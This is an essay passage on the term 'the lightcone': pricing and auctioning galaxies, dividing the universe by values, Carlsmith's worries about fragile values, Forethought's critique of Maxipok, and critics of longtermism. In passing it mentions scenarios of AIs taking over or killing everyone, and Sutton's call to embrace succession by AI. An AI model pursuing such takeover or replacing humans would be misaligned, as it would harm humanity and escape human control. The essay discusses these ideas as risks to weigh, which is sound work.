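If no single group should have the lightcone, people need some way to share it, and one suggestion is to sell it. Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reported in August that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the founder of the investment firm Situational Awareness, said he was saving up to buy galaxies. The headline's objection is that he was ignoring the speed of light. The speed of light doesn't rule out such a purchase, but it would make the property strange, because an owner who stayed on Earth would never receive a photograph sent back from most of the galaxies within reach.

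The AI researcher Thomas Kwa estimated in 2026 that a typical galaxy would sell at auction for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. For the upper figure, Kwa divided all the world's assets, about $500 trillion, by the 20 billion galaxies within reach. Counting only investable assets gives about $13,000. Kwa set the lower figure at 1% of the upper one, reasoning that if galaxies sold for less, a later government would declare the auction unfair and undo the sales.

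At $25,000 a galaxy, a person with the average wealth of about $60,000 could afford two and a half. This equals dividing 20 billion galaxies among 8 billion people, because Kwa assumes that today's investments will keep their share of the world's wealth until the auction. Kwa holds the estimate only weakly and says it could fail mainly if the very rich or AIs own assets that grow much faster than everyone else's, or if AIs take over.

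Readers doubted that assumption too. One argued that fortunes need constant management, and that over long periods the wealth tends to pass to the managers or to revolutionaries. Another thought that capital earns returns today because production needs it, and that very advanced technology might end that need. Kwa's price also depends on what people want galaxies for. If settlers must keep exchanging messages with the rest of civilisation, only the nearer galaxies are worth much, and those would cost more.

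One reader accepted the estimate but argued against buying. By their figures, about $20 million invested well now would buy a millionth of the lightcone, but altruists could do 100 times as much good by donating the money. This reader treats the lightcone as property that can be priced and owned in fractions.

A proposal on LessWrong called "stratified utopia" would divide the lightcone by what people value instead of by what they can pay. Many people mostly want good things close to home, such as friends, children and a familiar Earth. Some also want to maximise wellbeing across the universe, and distant galaxies matter far more for that than Earth does. So Earth and its surroundings could be used to satisfy the first set of values, and nearly everything else could be used for the second. The philosopher William MacAskill described a similar trade in 2025, in which the Milky Way becomes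 a familiar kind of utopia and total utilitarians get all the other accessible galaxies.

The proposal uses a simple bargaining model to show why both sides might agree. Let x be the share of nearby resources that goes to the side with universe-wide values, and y its share of distant resources. The home-loving side's score is 100(1 − x) + (1 − y), which weights nearby resources 100 times more than distant ones. The universe-wide side's score is x + 100y, which reverses those weights. If the two sides split everything in half, each scores 50.5. If the home-loving side takes everything nearby and the other side takes everything distant, each scores 100, and neither has to persuade the other about ethics.

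The author still gives this outcome only about a 5% chance, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of four conditions that must all hold. Resources would have to end up with whoever values them most (75%), both kinds of values would need comparable influence when the division takes place (50%), the two would have to remain compatible (45%), and the arrangement would have to last (30%).

Critics disputed the assumption of compatibility. Someone who sees wild nature as a mass of suffering and someone who would hate to live in a world managed by AI can't both have the Earth they want. The author replied that people with the first view usually care about scale, so they would care more about the distant galaxies than about Earth, but conceded that some conflicts over nearby things would remain. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem, others would mourn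 the loss of the Al-Aqsa Mosque, which stands on the same site, and no number of galaxies would compensate either group. One critic also doubted that anyone would bargain at all, and expected one winner to take everything in a war over the future.

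## Is it grandiose to talk about the lightcone?

Critics find it grandiose to talk of winning, buying or dividing the lightcone. Some object to the word, but most object to the beliefs of the people who use it. One way to tell the difference is to replace "the lightcone" with Ord's drier term, "the affectable universe". If the sentence is still just as objectionable, the objection is to the beliefs behind it.

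### A prize with an owner

"The lightcone" sounds like a single object that somebody could own, unlike a light cone in physics, so it seems natural to ask who should get it. Altman's worry about one company capturing it would sound stranger in Ord's terms, so the word is partly to blame for how grandiose the worry sounds.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *An Even Deeper Atheism* that the beliefs behind the word can also push people towards seeking control. The essay starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human values are "fragile", meaning a future missing just one part of them could be worthless. For example, a civilisation that kept all our values except our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever.

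Values that lead to the same choices in everyday life can lead to different ones when someone pursues them to extremes. Carlsmith illustrates this with a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger staying on that stretch can take any of them. Beyond it, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

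If someone will eventually be powerful enough to rearrange everything within reach, and slightly wrong values would ruin the result, then whoever has that power must have exactly the right values. Yudkowsky uses this reasoning to explain the danger from AI, and Carlsmith asks why it doesn't apply to people too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with simulated lives cut off from reality, but Yudkowsky counts both as ruined futures. Utilitarians who want the most happiness get on well today with those who only want the least suffering, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might leave it empty.

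By this logic, you should trust nobody with the future except yourself exactly as you are now. You shouldn't trust even your later self, since reading a book might change your values a little.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and thinks that many people would create a far better future than an AI with arbitrary goals. He argues that the usual assumptions lead toward the conclusion unless, for example, people come to agree as they reflect, or small differences in values matter less than Yudkowsky thinks. Carlsmith also suggests that much of the trouble comes from imagining anyone as "dictator of the lightcone". People have never all shared the same values, and they live together partly because checks and balances prevent any one of them from taking over. But a balance of power among AIs would not help us much if they were all far stronger than humans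 and indifferent to us.

Yudkowsky's side has a good reply. If AI kills everyone, nobody's values win, so asking whose values will win is like fighting over a poisoned banana. Carlsmith agrees that people sometimes need to put such disputes aside.

One reader of the essay questioned the fear of different values. If adding powerful beings with different values always made us worse off, population growth would too. But the reader doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though each person in the smaller world would have a larger share of the power. The reader acknowledged that the comparison fails if AIs are warlike or band together against us. Still, it shows that we can often live well among people we disagree with, without controlling them.

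Carlsmith's argument would be the same if everyone said "the affectable universe", because it depends on the beliefs that one agent will take everything and that a near miss is worthless.

### Won or lost

Talk of winning or losing the lightcone makes the future seem to have only two possible outcomes. Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule fits this view. Under the rule, anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

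*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues against the rule. The rule would be justified if the future were almost certain to be either close to worthless or extremely good, and nothing we did could produce a result in between. The paper calls this assumption Dichotomy.

Without Dichotomy, Maxipok can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also be more authoritarian, making the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts. If V is the value of surviving without this government, the expected value is 0.99V without it and 0.95V with it. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government, because only the risk of catastrophe counts under that principle.

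The paper separates the two effects with a formula. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do. The gain from an action x, compared with a baseline b in which we do nothing useful, is (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b). In this example, the first term is +0.01V because the risk is lower, and the second is −0.05V because the future is worse. If Dichotomy were true, the second term would be negligible for every important decision.

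One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will gradually improve until it is close to the best possible. But an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid learning it. A more sophisticated version is that very rich people run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest on moral goals. According to the paper, those goals could be mistaken, and the money could go to building endless temples. Some selfish desires might also have no limit, such as a desire to collect galaxies. One reader thought that people who sincerely wanted to do whatever is right would come to agree as they shared information. That may be true, but the argument doesn't cover people who want something else.

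Another argument is that value has an upper limit. A hundred billion people living wonderful lives in peace may already seem close to the best possible future, in which case most futures that go reasonably well would be nearly as good as possible. The paper replies that suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If a future that uses very few of them is already close to the best, a hell that uses all of them could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one-in-10^22 chance of such a hell could then make human survival bad on average, so this view would favour extinction over Maxipok.

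A reader objected that people in a hell would end their lives if they could, so enormous numbers of miserable lives are unlikely unless someone creates them as a threat. That argument makes a hell less likely, but nobody could be confident that the chance is below one in 10^22. A better objection might be that no sensible view should depend on probabilities that small.

Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of resources were over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. A future would then either use its resources that way or be nearly worthless by comparison. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But few people would give up ten years as good as their best moments for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years.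 *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no side on this.

The paper also has an objection that applies even if the best use is that much better. Different groups may control different parts of space. If one group uses half the resources in the best way and another wastes the rest, the future will be about half as good as it could have been. The division could also last indefinitely, because a star system may be easier to defend than to attack. Small changes in who gets what at the start would then matter for a very long time.

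One reader argued that dividing space might support Dichotomy. With a vast number of groups, good and bad choices would average out, so every future in which we survive might be about equally good, and survival would matter most. But the argument works only if the groups choose independently. If most of them inherit their laws and values from a few governments or companies on Earth, they could all make the same bad choices.

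Others defended Maxipok as a practical guide. Bostrom called it at best a rule of thumb, and exceptions don't refute a rule of thumb unless someone has a better one. One defender suggested that most permanent mistakes would destroy over 90% of the future's value, which would make them existential catastrophes anyway. Another pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. These are good reasons to prioritize preventing catastrophes, but they don't show that everything else is unimportant. The paper recommends working on any decision that could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%.

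The word doesn't require Dichotomy. People who want to divide the lightcone already talk about owning a millionth of it.

### Whose lives seem to matter

Outside critics often say that talk of cosmic stakes makes the speaker look important and everyone else negligible. The science journalist Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in cosmology, says in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025) that seeing the universe as "a giant well of resources" misses much of what makes life meaningful. He also thinks these ideas give technology leaders "moral absolution" by letting them believe that whatever makes them rich is also what humanity needs.

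Some of Becker's arguments do little to weaken Bostrom's. Tushnet (2026), in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, quotes a calculation from Becker's 2025 book that energy use growing at today's rate would need every star in the observable universe within 3,700 years. Like Sandberg and Manheim's figures, this shows that steady growth can't last forever, and Becker directs it at Jeff Bezos. It doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, which requires only that a civilisation eventually uses the resources, at whatever speed. Becker also compares filling space with people to imperialism, but imperialism was wrong because of what it did to people who already lived in the conquered places, so the comparison would hold only for galaxies that have inhabitants.

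The charge that longtermism makes living people negligible is harder to dismiss. Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, argues that a future "ballooned in importance" diminishes both the past and the people alive today. Kessler cites Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by one part in 10^20 would be worth 10^20 lives, over ten billion times the present population. Kessler also quotes Nick Beckstead, who wrote in 2013 that it now seemed substantially more important to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal. Beckstead's reason was that people in rich countries are more productive and innovative, so saving them affects the future more.

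Longtermists can reply that a larger future doesn't make anyone's life worth less. But money spent on the future can't also be spent on people who need help now, and Beckstead's comparison shows that considering distant effects can change which of those people come first. Not every longtermist goes that far. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes longtermism as the view that long-term effects are one of the most important considerations in ethics, which leaves room for others. A critical review of Becker's *More Everything Forever* complains that the book says little about effective altruists' work against poverty and malaria. The reviewer adds that Ord and MacAskill give away large parts of their incomes.

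Becker also writes, "Be a longtermist, and you can ignore conventional morality", in a passage quoted in Kritik Bakis' *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*. The same reviewer answers that nearly all utilitarians think people should follow ordinary moral rules almost all the time. Critics see an obvious counterexample in Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, funded longtermist causes and was arrested for fraud in 2022. His case shows that someone with good intentions about the far future can still be dishonest, though it doesn't prove that longtermism led to the fraud.

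Émile Torres, a former longtermist, goes further in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*. Torres says that powerful people in technology have a "grandiose" eschatology, or belief about how the world ends, in which digital minds replace humanity and harvest the cosmic endowment. Torres finds it most frightening that some of them welcome this. For instance, the computer scientist Richard Sutton has said that we should embrace our succession by AI.

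Torres includes Yudkowsky, who has said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. Yudkowsky added that we don't face this choice, and he opposes building such AIs in the near future. Still, anyone who cares only about the total amount of value in the lightcone has no special reason to want humans in it. Other people use the word for a future full of humans, so a listener can't tell from the word alone who is supposed to live there.

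*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* says that Torres's earlier essays misdescribe longtermism and overlook how much longtermists differ. Torres also uses extinction to convey the stakes, calling longtermism as serious a threat as thermonuclear war. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether cosmic ambitions raise the risk of AI ending humanity than about whether AI could do so.

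Press critics have connected these ambitions to money and power. O'Sullivan (2025) says in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology's "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep us safe from it. Bucar (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* that such beliefs about the ultimate future are already shaping how companies develop AI. Maréchal (2026) says in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that if AI will solve all our problems, building it as fast as possible starts to look like a moral duty as well as a superb investment. Lennard (2026) objects in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that framing the future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons.

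The hurry that Maréchal describes doesn't follow from astronomical stakes. Under Bostrom's 2003 argument, a small gain in safety would be worth millions of years of delay. But company leaders who believe that only they can build AI safely can use the same stakes to justify racing ahead. Their profits are a good reason to want evidence from people with nothing to gain, though profiting doesn't make their claims false.

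There is also a statistical reason to doubt anyone who claims to be deciding the fate of the lightcone. If the future contains 10^58 lives, almost nobody in history will be in a position to determine how the rest of it goes. People who live before humanity settles space, including those alive today, could be exceptions, because early decisions can have unusually large effects. But a particular person or company that claims such influence still needs evidence for it.

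### A moral claim inside a physics term

The criticism that applies most directly to the word is that it hides a disputed moral claim inside a term from physics. Consider the sentence "The lightcone is at stake in how AI turns out." Spelled out, it usually means something like this:

1. Light leaving Earth now could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies.
2. People or machines from Earth could settle many of them.
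3. What happens with AI in the next few decades could determine, for billions of years, whether anyone settles them and what they do there.
4. We can predictably improve the odds of a good result.
5. The future gets better roughly in proportion to the number of good lives in it.

Only the claim about light comes from the physics of light cones. Anyone who accepts standard cosmology should accept it, allowing for uncertainty about the number of galaxies. Settlement also depends partly on physics, but someone could doubt that any machine will ever survive the journey.

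The next two claims are about probability. A historian might think that no decision made this century could still matter in a billion years. Someone else might agree that AI will shape the distant future but doubt that we can tell which actions would help.

The last claim is a value judgment, so observations can't test it. Someone who thinks creating happy people is neither good nor bad could accept all the earlier claims and still see no loss if distant galaxies stay empty.

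People who hear only the short sentence may accept all five claims because it sounds like physics, or reject all five because it sounds like science fiction. "The affectable universe is at stake" would have the same problem. Saying which claim you mean helps people who haven't heard the argument, though a short name saves time among those who have. Opponents use the term too. In *A Harmful Idea*, a critic mocks the hope of building computer simulations that "clutter every corner of our future light cone".

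The term is also more precise than most grand language, such as "the fate of the cosmos", because the lightcone has a boundary that cosmologists can calculate and correct. The region they calculate is enormous, but its size is no reason to think the calculation is wrong. Large claims about what we can do there need good evidence, because a small mistake in a probability can change the expected value by a huge amount.

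People can worry about AI without considering the lightcone. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive today would mean 80 million expected deaths, even if no human ever left Earth. In 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention other galaxies or future generations, and someone who cares only about people alive today could sign it, though Kessler cites it as a sign of longtermism's influence.
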